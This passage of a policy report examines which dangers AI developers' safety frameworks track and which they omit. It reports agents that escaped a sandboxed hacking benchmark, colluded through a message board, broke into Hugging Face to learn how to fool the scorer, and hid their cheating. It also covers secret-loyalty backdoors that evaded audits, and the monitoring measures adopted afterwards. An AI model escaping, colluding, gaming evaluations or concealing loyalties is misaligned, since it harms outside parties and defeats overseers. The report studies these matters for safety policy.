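The best defence of the entry criteria is that frameworks are built for a particular kind of danger. Their main measures are to secure a model against theft, restrict what it will do, and delay its release or development. These work well against a weapon that one group could build with one model. They do much less about harm that results from millions of ordinary decisions, and reducing that harm may require changes to law, schools or professional rules.

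Meta argued in 2025 that its approach let it concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes without "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". Every tracked category also takes up specialists' time. A company that promised to stop work over dozens of dangers would probably not keep the promise for long.

The best objection to the entry criteria is that a danger that fails one of them can lose almost all the protection the frameworks offer. A harm can be severe, plausible and new, and still get no threshold because nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI and Meta both say they handle other risks elsewhere, but neither framework specifies when the staff responsible for those risks would have to act.

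Because a danger must meet every criterion, each one also adds a chance of wrongly excluding it. Suppose a danger meets all five, and a company judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time. If the company's errors are independent, the danger has a 59% chance of getting onto the list (0.9⁵). Real errors probably overlap, so the chance of inclusion would be higher, but adding another criterion can shorten the list and never lengthen it. The companies' reviews could correct some of these mistakes later, provided someone keeps watching the dangers that didn't qualify.

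Outsiders can rarely check for such mistakes. Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% for justifying their exclusions. Meta was not among them, although it had published its criteria before OpenAI did. A company can publish clear criteria without explaining how it applied them to any particular danger. Even OpenAI never said which criterion persuasion had failed.

The defence justifies keeping many dangers out of the tier that can stop a release, but it doesn't explain why companies say so little about the dangers they rejected. They could name each one, the criterion it failed and the evidence that would change their minds. OpenAI nearly did this for nuclear weapons in a single paragraph.

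## Which serious risks does almost no one test for?

A company can list a danger and still not test for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests that eight developers reported for one 2025 model each. Five reported testing for both hacking and biological or chemical risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests for AI R&D automation. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no tests in any of the institute's four categories, although they may have run tests without publishing them. Anthropic's policy at the time had thresholds for chemical weapons, but the company ran no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave priority to biology.

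Other dangers are missing from most of the lists. Five of them could plausibly do as much harm as the dangers that companies do track:

- a small group uses AI to seize power
- people gradually lose influence over their own institutions as AI takes over the work
- many AI agents, each safe alone, cause harm together
- AI automates weapons research outside biology, chemistry and nuclear physics
- so many people depend on AI advice that a fault in a few models misleads a whole society

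In the grid below, "threshold" means that someone tests for the danger and has set a level at which stronger safeguards apply. "Tested" means that someone measures the danger, or an important part of it, but has set no such level. "Named" means that a document mentions the danger, or part of it, but doesn't describe a test.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | UK institute | CAISI | EU Code | SB 53 |
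|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group seizes power | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Gradual loss of influence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Many agents together | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weapons research outside CBRN | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent |
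| Dependence on AI advice | Named | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent |

No cell contains a threshold, and 29 of the 35 are marked "absent". The company columns cover only frameworks and OpenAI's legal list, so they leave out tests a company runs elsewhere. The institute columns cover only published work, and CAISI's entry for weapons is unclear because some of its work is classified. In the EU Code column, "absent" means the danger is not one of the four that every signatory must assess, though a company could add any of these five through its own search for further risks.

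### A small group seizes power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work.

Developers could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes an argument by three researchers that such systems would pretend to put the law first while covertly serving that person or group. A few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce, because software is easy to copy. Government officials or foreign adversaries could plant such a loyalty, but the researchers consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest danger,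 especially those who have already replaced their employees with AI.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use models internally, describes a way to seize power that doesn't require a model with hidden loyalties. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Nobody checks what they do with it, and they eventually use it to gather power for themselves. The primer also describes an unplanned seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations.

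There are good reasons to think the danger is remote at present. No AI company has an army, today's models couldn't replace one, and a plotter would face rivals with models nearly as good. These reasons become weaker if progress speeds up, because a lead of a few months is then worth more. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of progress at the old rate. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation to subvert their own systems when a breakthrough suddenly puts their company far ahead.

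Anthropic is the only one of the seven that addresses the danger directly. It recommends that any developer whose models have automated AI research show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require internal usage rules and controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic offers this as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as a commitment.

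Anthropic does promise to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI, and for training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. It also promises to state in its risk reports whether it thinks it meets the standard it recommends at each threshold it has crossed. Since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold for automated research, its next report should show how close it is to controlling its own leaders.

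Anthropic's existing protections appear to be incomplete. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that few employees could do so and that they added little to the risks it was then considering. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy still approve the company's risk reports. However, at least 200 employees see each report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously.

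OpenAI and Google guard mainly against outsiders and misbehaving models. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that crosses a misuse threshold, but not before using it internally, so the rule would not cover an employee who misused the model at work. OpenAI's legal list applies to some models used only internally, but for those it addresses the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI also lists multi-party approval among its controls on access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. That should make it harder for one employee to steal or alter a model, but it would help little if the approvers were involved.

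Researchers have made some measurements of secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small open-weight models to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit harmful acts that would help him, and behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it and almost never in others.

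The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty as an auditor would who could talk to a model but not look inside it. None of their five standard techniques exposed it when the auditor knew only that a model might be secretly loyal to someone. When they gave the auditor the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. Even when the auditor knew everything in advance, loyal-looking answers were not reliable evidence of tampering. In 20 conversations run by an automated auditing tool, the smallest model gave such answers 70% of the time before any tampering and 40% of the time after it.

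Auditors had more success when another AI model read samples of the training data. It picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely. The experiment involved small models and one narrow loyalty, and auditors might find a broader loyalty more easily. But the result suggests that outsiders need access to training data, which only the developer holds, and in the case that most worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the suspects are the developer's own leaders.

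Building on this, a developer could plant a harmless loyalty, such as a preference for a fictional company, in 20 models and mix them with untouched ones. Independent auditors with full access to the data and logs would then try to identify the 20. If they found them all without wrongly flagging many of the others, they could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar loyalties. A separate exercise could test the controls on people. A trusted employee with high-level access would try to retrain a model or switch off its safeguards without permission, and the auditors would record how long it took anyone to notice.

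### People lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. As AI systems take over the work, institutions need people less and so have less reason to respond to them.

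Each step may look sensible to the person taking it. A firm that keeps slow human managers could lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules will get more done. The changes can also reinforce one another, since a company that no longer depends on human workers can use its wealth to influence politics and culture. If people then wanted to reverse course, they might no longer have the means.

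The strongest reply is that people would still own the companies, vote in elections and write the laws. Earlier waves of automation displaced many workers without taking away their political rights. The reply seems right for the next few years at least, but it assumes institutions will keep enforcing rights no matter who does the work. The nearest historical comparison is with governments that rely on oil revenue and so need little tax from their citizens. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes such governments less accountable, so the comparison can't settle the question.

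None of the seven covers this danger, even under loss of control. OpenAI's legal list defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A government could keep all three abilities and never use them, because its offices would stop working without the model. Google comes a little closer by setting its thresholds for machine-learning research at abilities that, if managed badly, could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", but it applies the idea only to AI research.

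The danger depends on what thousands of organisations do with a model, so an audit of those organisations could measure it, but no test of the model before release could. Suppose a benefits office makes 2,000 decisions a day on an AI system's recommendations. If ten officials review them in eight-hour shifts, each decision gets 2.4 minutes of human attention. If the office cuts the reviewers to one, each decision gets about 14 seconds, although a person still officially approves every one.

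Auditors could test how well an office's reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by inserting, say, 50 clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers overturn. Airport security managers do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50 one year and 15 two years later, the office would have lost much of its control even though no rules had changed. Auditors could also ask an office to work without the AI for a week and see which decisions it could still make.

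National audit offices could run these checks in government now, though they would have more trouble getting access to private companies. Developers could help by publishing how often their business customers let models act without a person's approval. Either measure could show people losing influence in places where it matters, but would not show whether their influence over society as a whole was falling.

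### Many agents cause harm together

Testers usually examine one model at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that this misses dangers that arise when AI agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude in ways their owners don't want. Interactions between simple trading programs have already gone badly wrong. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, as automated traders reacted to one another.

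The practical objection to testing groups of agents is that nobody can test every combination. Ten different agents make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and each group could be doing many different things. Regulators already have protections in some places where agents interact, such as rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. If a group of agents carries out a cyberattack, companies can treat it as a cyber risk.

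The objection is much weaker when the agents are copies of one model, built and run by a single company. Suppose each copy breaks its rules in one task out of 1,000, a rate that may look acceptable. If 1,000 copies each do one task, the chance that at least one breaks the rules is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if the copies never communicate. If they can exchange messages, a copy that finds a way around a safeguard can tell the other 999. The risk from groups of agents is no longer hypothetical, since many agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

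OpenAI has begun to address the risks from interacting agents. One of its research categories, undermining safeguards, includes a model that colludes with the models overseeing it. In November 2026, OpenAI said its new safety process tests whether its models can contact agents that they should be isolated from. Of the developers' lists compared earlier, only the Shanghai AI Laboratory's has a separate heading for collusion. Google's wider safety research also considers interacting agents, but its framework has no level for them. California's law could still apply after a cyberattack that the agents carried out by themselves.

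A developer could test for the danger by giving the same tasks to single copies of a model and to groups of copies that can communicate. If a single copy breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, 1,000 copies doing one task each, separately, should break it about once in total. If testers found 50 violations when the copies could communicate, the groups would be spreading or encouraging the behaviour. If violations exceeded a set multiple of the expected number, the developer could limit the size of groups until the rate fell. It would need to repeat the test with larger groups, since a group of ten might not behave like a group of 1,000.

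Tests of a single company's agents wouldn't cover how agents from different companies interact in a market or on the internet. Developers could swap agents for joint tests, but they would have to share access to unreleased models, and they may prefer to have an institute such as UK AISI run the tests.

### Weapons research outside biology

Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends to weapons development. A country that could design drones, missiles or sensors much faster than its rivals might gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals that feared this might also attack early.

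Physical work limits how much AI can speed up weapons development. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with three for design and analysis and seven for building, testing and production. If AI made the design and analysis instantaneous, the programme would still take seven years, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast. But if engineers need nine months to write better steering software for existing drones and three months to test it, writing the software instantly would make the project four times as fast. The danger is therefore greatest for weapons that armies can improve without building much. Advances in robotics could extend the danger to other weapons by speeding up the physical work.

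Governments also want this ability, whereas they don't want AI to help terrorists make a virus. Military research is lawful, and many people would consider a stronger national defence a benefit. A threshold in a company's public framework might limit what the company sells, but a state with its own models could carry on regardless.

Anthropic says it tests only AI research for now because that work probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. It also argues that automated AI research alone could very quickly bring on all the other threats it lists. In 2024 it suggested that the ability to automate AI research might be an early warning for other fields. That's plausible but unproven. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, while weapons engineers have to build things, so a model could transform AI research without helping much with missile design. A model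 good at engineering could also help with missiles before it transformed AI research.

OpenAI mentions the military only as a target, in its concern that someone could use Critical cyber abilities to hack military systems. Its research category for nuclear and radiological weapons doesn't cover conventional weapons. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Europe has left much of this subject to defence ministries.

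Those ministries also have reason to test for backdoors. According to *AI Integrity*, a foreign state might plant one in an autonomous drone, so that the drone worked normally in trials but refused to attack anything bearing that state's markings. The audits for secret loyalties described above would help find such a backdoor.

To measure how much a model speeds up weapons design, a government laboratory could give an old, solved problem to two groups of engineers with security clearance and let only one group use the model. It would then compare how long each group took to produce a design that met the original specification in simulation. Anthropic already counts a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration, so the threshold could be half the normal time. The laboratory would publish only whether a model had crossed the threshold, because details would help other weapons designers. Repeating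 the trial on successive models would also show whether progress in AI research gives early warning of progress in other fields.

### Society depends on AI advice

People have always relied on doctors, newspapers and friends who disagree with one another. Suppose 10,000 doctors each get 1% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On any question, about 100 doctors are wrong and the other 9,900 can correct them. If everyone instead asks one AI model that is also wrong 1% of the time, the advice is just as accurate on average, but on one question in 100 everyone is wrong at once. If people have also stopped learning how to check the answers, the mistake could last a long time.

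The main argument against treating this as a severe risk is that AI advice may be much better than what people had before. Someone who couldn't afford a lawyer or get a doctor's appointment may well benefit from asking a chatbot. Most bad advice also does limited harm to one person, who can get a second opinion. This makes the danger easy to overlook. A model that made fewer mistakes than a doctor would be worth using widely, but as more people used it, its remaining mistakes would affect more of them at the same time.

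Most existing measurements, including the UK AISI and OpenAI work described earlier, concern emotional dependence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Those tests help to judge a model's advice, but they don't show whether users could manage without it.

OpenAI is also trying to address the problem through its models' behaviour. In October 2026 it made human agency one of five core values in its Model Spec, and it wants its models to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA. OpenAI hasn't said how it would check whether users get better or worse at this.

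Researchers could measure dependence on AI advice directly with an experiment that lasted months. They would ask 600 volunteers to make realistic financial decisions regularly, and give a random half of them an AI adviser. After six months, both groups would make new decisions without it. Later, both would get an adviser that was sometimes wrong. Researchers would measure dependence by how much worse the group used to the AI decided alone, and how much more of the bad advice it accepted. A developer could set a threshold at, for example, accepting bad advice 1.5 times as often as the other group.

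Measuring whether different models make the same mistakes would be much cheaper. If four models are each wrong on 5% of questions, and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on about six questions in a million (0.05⁴). Testers could ask four leading models 1,000 questions with known answers. If all four gave the same wrong answer to even five, asking a second model would protect people much less than they might expect. Any institute or university could run this test today.

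### Why these dangers are missing

Developers and governments rarely explain why they don't test for a danger, so the reasons in this table are mostly inferences. The last two columns show who might deal with the danger instead and what they would probably miss.

| Danger | Probable reason | Who else might act | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group seizes power | Seems unlikely | Police, courts, competition authorities | Loyalties hidden in a model; misuse by authorised staff |
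| Gradual loss of influence | Hard to measure | Legislatures, audit offices | Changes in private companies; slow shifts in who really decides |
| Many agents together | Hard to measure | Regulators of finance and infrastructure | Agents in unregulated sectors or inside AI companies |
| Weapons research outside CBRN | Hard to measure; other bodies' job | Defence ministries | Dangers from the ministries' own programmes |
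| Dependence on AI advice | Harm to each user is small; other bodies' job | Medical, financial and consumer regulators | Errors shared across models; loss of skill |

A danger's low probability is not enough reason to ignore it. Neither OpenAI nor the Frontier Model Forum requires a danger to be likely before including it, and a catastrophic biological attack is on every list even though it is unlikely in any one year. A company could still argue that the path to an AI-assisted coup is too speculative, but then it should say which step it doubts. If it doubts that AI can do the work of officials and soldiers, it could name the abilities that would change its mind.

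Difficulty of measurement is a better explanation, though it fits some dangers better than others. Nobody has a good way to measure a whole society's loss of influence, and such a slow harm would also be hard to fit within the companies' entry criteria. But researchers can already plant loyalties in models and look for them, and a developer can compare one copy of its model with 1,000 copies. These tests would be no cruder than the early biology tests, which companies used while they worked on better ones.

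Leaving a danger to another body makes sense only if that body can detect it. Competition authorities can block a merger or stop a dominant company from abusing its position, but they would not normally inspect training data to find out whose interests a model serves. Election authorities, which check campaign spending and count votes, can't see what a chatbot tells millions of voters in private. Both would depend on developers for evidence, and most of the reporting duties on developers cover only the dangers already on the lists.

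Prosecutors might struggle to prosecute a case in which a chief executive ordered a secret loyalty built into an AI model. In the United States they would probably have to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI Integrity* found no court ruling on whether that law applies to employees who subvert a model they have permission to work on.

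## Were the harms seen so far on the lists?

The dangers that almost no one tests for are still mostly hypothetical. Other AI harms have already happened, and comparing them with the lists is a rough check on what developers and governments chose to watch. The table covers eight cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Known harm | Category | Had a threshold or test anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
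| A criminal uses Claude for extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations; some demands above $500,000 | Cyberattacks | Partly: Anthropic tested for hacking but had no threshold |
| A state-backed group spies with Claude, September 2025 | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Cyberattacks | Partly, as above |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Limited private data taken | Cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes, but the safeguards did not cover the test |
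| AI intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Unauthorised access to a government website | Cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes, in general terms |
| An OpenAI model gets online during training, September 2026 | Limited internet access | Loss of control | Yes: a monitor caught it |
| Suicides after long chatbot conversations, lawsuits from 2025 | Several deaths, with the cause in dispute | None | Ordinary safety tests, no threshold |
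| Grok makes sexual images of real people, early 2026 | An estimated 3 million images in 11 days | None | No threshold |
| AI-assisted fraud, United States, 2025 | About $893 million in reported losses | Cyberattacks, at Meta only | Meta named the danger without a figure |

### People attacking with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In its November account, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at four to six decisions per campaign. Only a few intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained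 that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify the account.

Anthropic had already reported a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. If all 17 had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's minimum for property losses.

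Both cases fit the cyber category. The spying campaign comes close to OpenAI's High threshold, but Anthropic had no such threshold at the time. Its staff caught the group by watching how customers used the model, which doesn't depend on a capability rating. California's narrow definition of a cyberattack probably wouldn't cover the campaign either, because people made the main decisions.

### Break-ins by models under test

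The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of hacking ability, one of the dangers on the lists. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on 898 tasks from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on the hard tasks got out of their sealed-off environment, reached the internet and broke into outside companies' systems. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

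The agents cooperated, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents spent most of their effort hiding that they had cheated. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

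OpenAI had foreseen in its 2025 framework that a model might break out of its sandbox, but it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to this evaluation. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym, and the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and supporting software. Testers remove such protections to see a model's full ability, so hacking tests become more dangerous as models improve, and a framework that governs release will not catch the problem.

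OpenAI also had warnings unrelated to capability scores. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what that meant, and they repaired the system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. The Preparedness Framework bases its ratings on what a model can do, so misbehaviour staff had already seen did not by itself trigger a pause.

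OpenAI's tests before release had also missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI described them in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in. The failures had appeared during limited use inside the company. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned.

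Anthropic and Meta later reported tests in which their models had reached real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of the Australian government's Medicare portal among the cases of misalignment that came to light after the Hugging Face incident. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so an intrusion there could matter far more than one at a company that hosts AI models, even if nobody loses money.

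These break-ins were hacking, but they were also loss of control because no person directed them. OpenAI's main framework has thresholds for hacking but only research categories for loss of control. OpenAI nevertheless called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### Harms to users and bystanders

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death. In November seven more lawsuits followed in California, four of them over suicides.

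OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. At that scale, even a small flaw in the model's behaviour could affect many people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since many people in distress would turn to whatever is available, and some may have found it helpful.

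OpenAI already had rules and tests for conversations about self-harm. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, like those at issue in the Raine lawsuit. So the company had anticipated the subject but had not tested it well enough. No result on these tests would have triggered a threshold. The same is true of bad medical advice. Business Today reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit claiming ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication.

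The sexual deepfakes came from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In the last days of 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not check whether the people in them had consented, so the number of victims is uncertain. In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

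A capability threshold would probably not have helped here, because software that could make such images had existed for years. Grok made them far easier to produce and share because xAI put the tool inside a network with hundreds of millions of users and did not block the requests. Cohere's framework lists child sexual exploitation but sets no threshold for it.

Fraud is harder to count because many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and many never report the fraud. The FBI's internet-crime report for 2025 recorded more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or around $40,000 each. That was about 4% of all the losses reported to the bureau that year. True losses are probably higher, though AI did not cause all of the recorded ones, since some of the criminals would have succeeded without it. The recorded total is less than 0.5% of OpenAI's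 apparent minimum for severe harm. Meta's framework fits fraud best because it lists large-scale scams.

Companies have other ways to deal with harms outside their frameworks, but in these cases the strongest measures came late. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, and xAI restricted Grok after governments began to intervene. These measures may still have limited further harm, but they did not help the people already hurt.

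### What the incident counts add

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Its commentary on the 2024 figures highlighted deepfake intimate images and a chatbot allegedly implicated in a teenager's suicide. The main frameworks have no threshold for either.

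The number of incidents in the database is a poor measure of how much harm AI does. People submit incidents mostly based on news stories, so the database over-represents dramatic events, well-known companies and countries whose press its editors can read. More coverage of AI would raise the count even if nothing else changed. One entry may describe a single fake video or a campaign with thousands of victims. For 2025, the FBI recorded about 60 AI-related complaints for every incident in the database.

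Harms inside companies are especially easy to miss. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". As the plaintiff's lawyer, he may be using a broad definition. But 80 is more than a fifth of the number of incidents in the database for 2025, and a collection built on press reports would miss any that OpenAI did not make public. Databases therefore probably understate the share of harms that only a developer can see.

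### What this comparison can't settle

Cyberattacks and loss of control belong on the lists, because both have now happened outside the laboratory. The unlisted harms have hurt far more people so far, so it is fair to criticize anyone who presents a framework as a full account of AI risk. But the companies say they wrote their frameworks for rare events with extreme consequences, and eight selected cases can't show how likely such events are.

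None of the eight involves biological weapons, which are on every list. If the chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe were 1% a year, two years would pass without one 98% of the time (0.99²). If the chance were an alarming 20% a year, two years would still pass without one 64% of the time (0.8²). Two years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.5. The safeguards may also have prevented an attack, in which case the absence of harm would be a reason to keep them.

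Near misses are more informative than years without incidents. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people could doubt that agents would escape a test, cooperate with one another and go unnoticed for a week. A much worse incident would probably involve the same steps. Biology has no comparable public record, because a novice who asks a model for help and then fails in the laboratory is unlikely to make the news. The evidence has to come from laboratory studies instead.

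### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its other reason for the safeguards was the Astra cyber rating, described earlier.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger barriers between OpenAI's training systems and the internet, and a staged monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it generates. When they find something suspicious, automated investigators review the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

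OpenAI also changed how it trains models. During the break-in, one agent had hesitated because its task didn't authorise an attack on a real company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents, and is rewarding models for saying that a task is broken or stopping safely when they can't complete it. Its incident plan now has clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a training run.

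Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the records of the break-in, the new system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor on the behaviour in that incident. An event in September was a better test. A model in training used a configuration error to get online, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the model had still got past barriers that OpenAI had just strengthened.

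OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the live internet. It has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that all requests to the models Control Room covers are blocked if it fails, and that every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI has also given the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* notes that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

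None of these measures added a risk category. By mid-November, OpenAI had still not published the revised Preparedness Framework or the framework for safety documentation during training that it announced in September. OpenAI's *Safety* web page, which collects its safety announcements, lists new protections for teenagers from late October as a separate item. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

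The only list that changed is the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz compares the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The old version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as sources of risk. The new one lists manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Manipulation by third parties fits what happened when one agent posted "GO". Mowshowitz regretted that OpenAI had merged misaligned goals with execution errors, because a model that pursues the wrong aim needs a different remedy from one that makes a mistake.

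The new monitoring rule may matter more than a new category would have. It applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation, whatever its ratings for biology or cyberattacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want to extend that approach to the whole industry. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported their proposal for shared limits on overall capability. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

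Limits of this kind could catch a dangerous model even if no one had named the danger in advance. They depend on a good measure of overall capability. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit on capability would have done little to prevent Grok's images, because several older models could have made them.

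## Does a shared list make safeguards fail together, and what would reduce that?

Shared limits on overall capability are among the few proposed safeguards that don't depend on a list of dangers. Most existing safeguards do, and the lists resemble one another. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. A hospital with three backup generators loses all of them if they draw on one fuel tank and the tank is empty. AI safeguards may have a similar weakness, for these reasons:

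- Developers, government institutes and lawmakers mostly work from one list of dangers.
- They assign tests, thresholds, specialist staff and outside testers by category.
- A danger missing from the list therefore meets no dedicated defence anywhere, and another company or institute that uses the same list adds no protection against it.

### How much sharing matters

Suppose three developers, an institute and a legislature each have a 30% chance of leaving a particular danger off their list. If they decide independently, all five miss it about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose that half the time they share one list, so they all catch the danger or all miss it. The chance that all five miss it rises to about 15% (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵), more than 60 times as high. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

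| Number of bodies | How often they share one list | Chance that all miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | 0.24% |
| 5 | 10% of the time | 3.2% |
| 5 | 25% of the time | 7.7% |
| 5 | Half the time | 15.1% |
| 10 | Half the time | 15.0% |
| 5 | Always | 30% |

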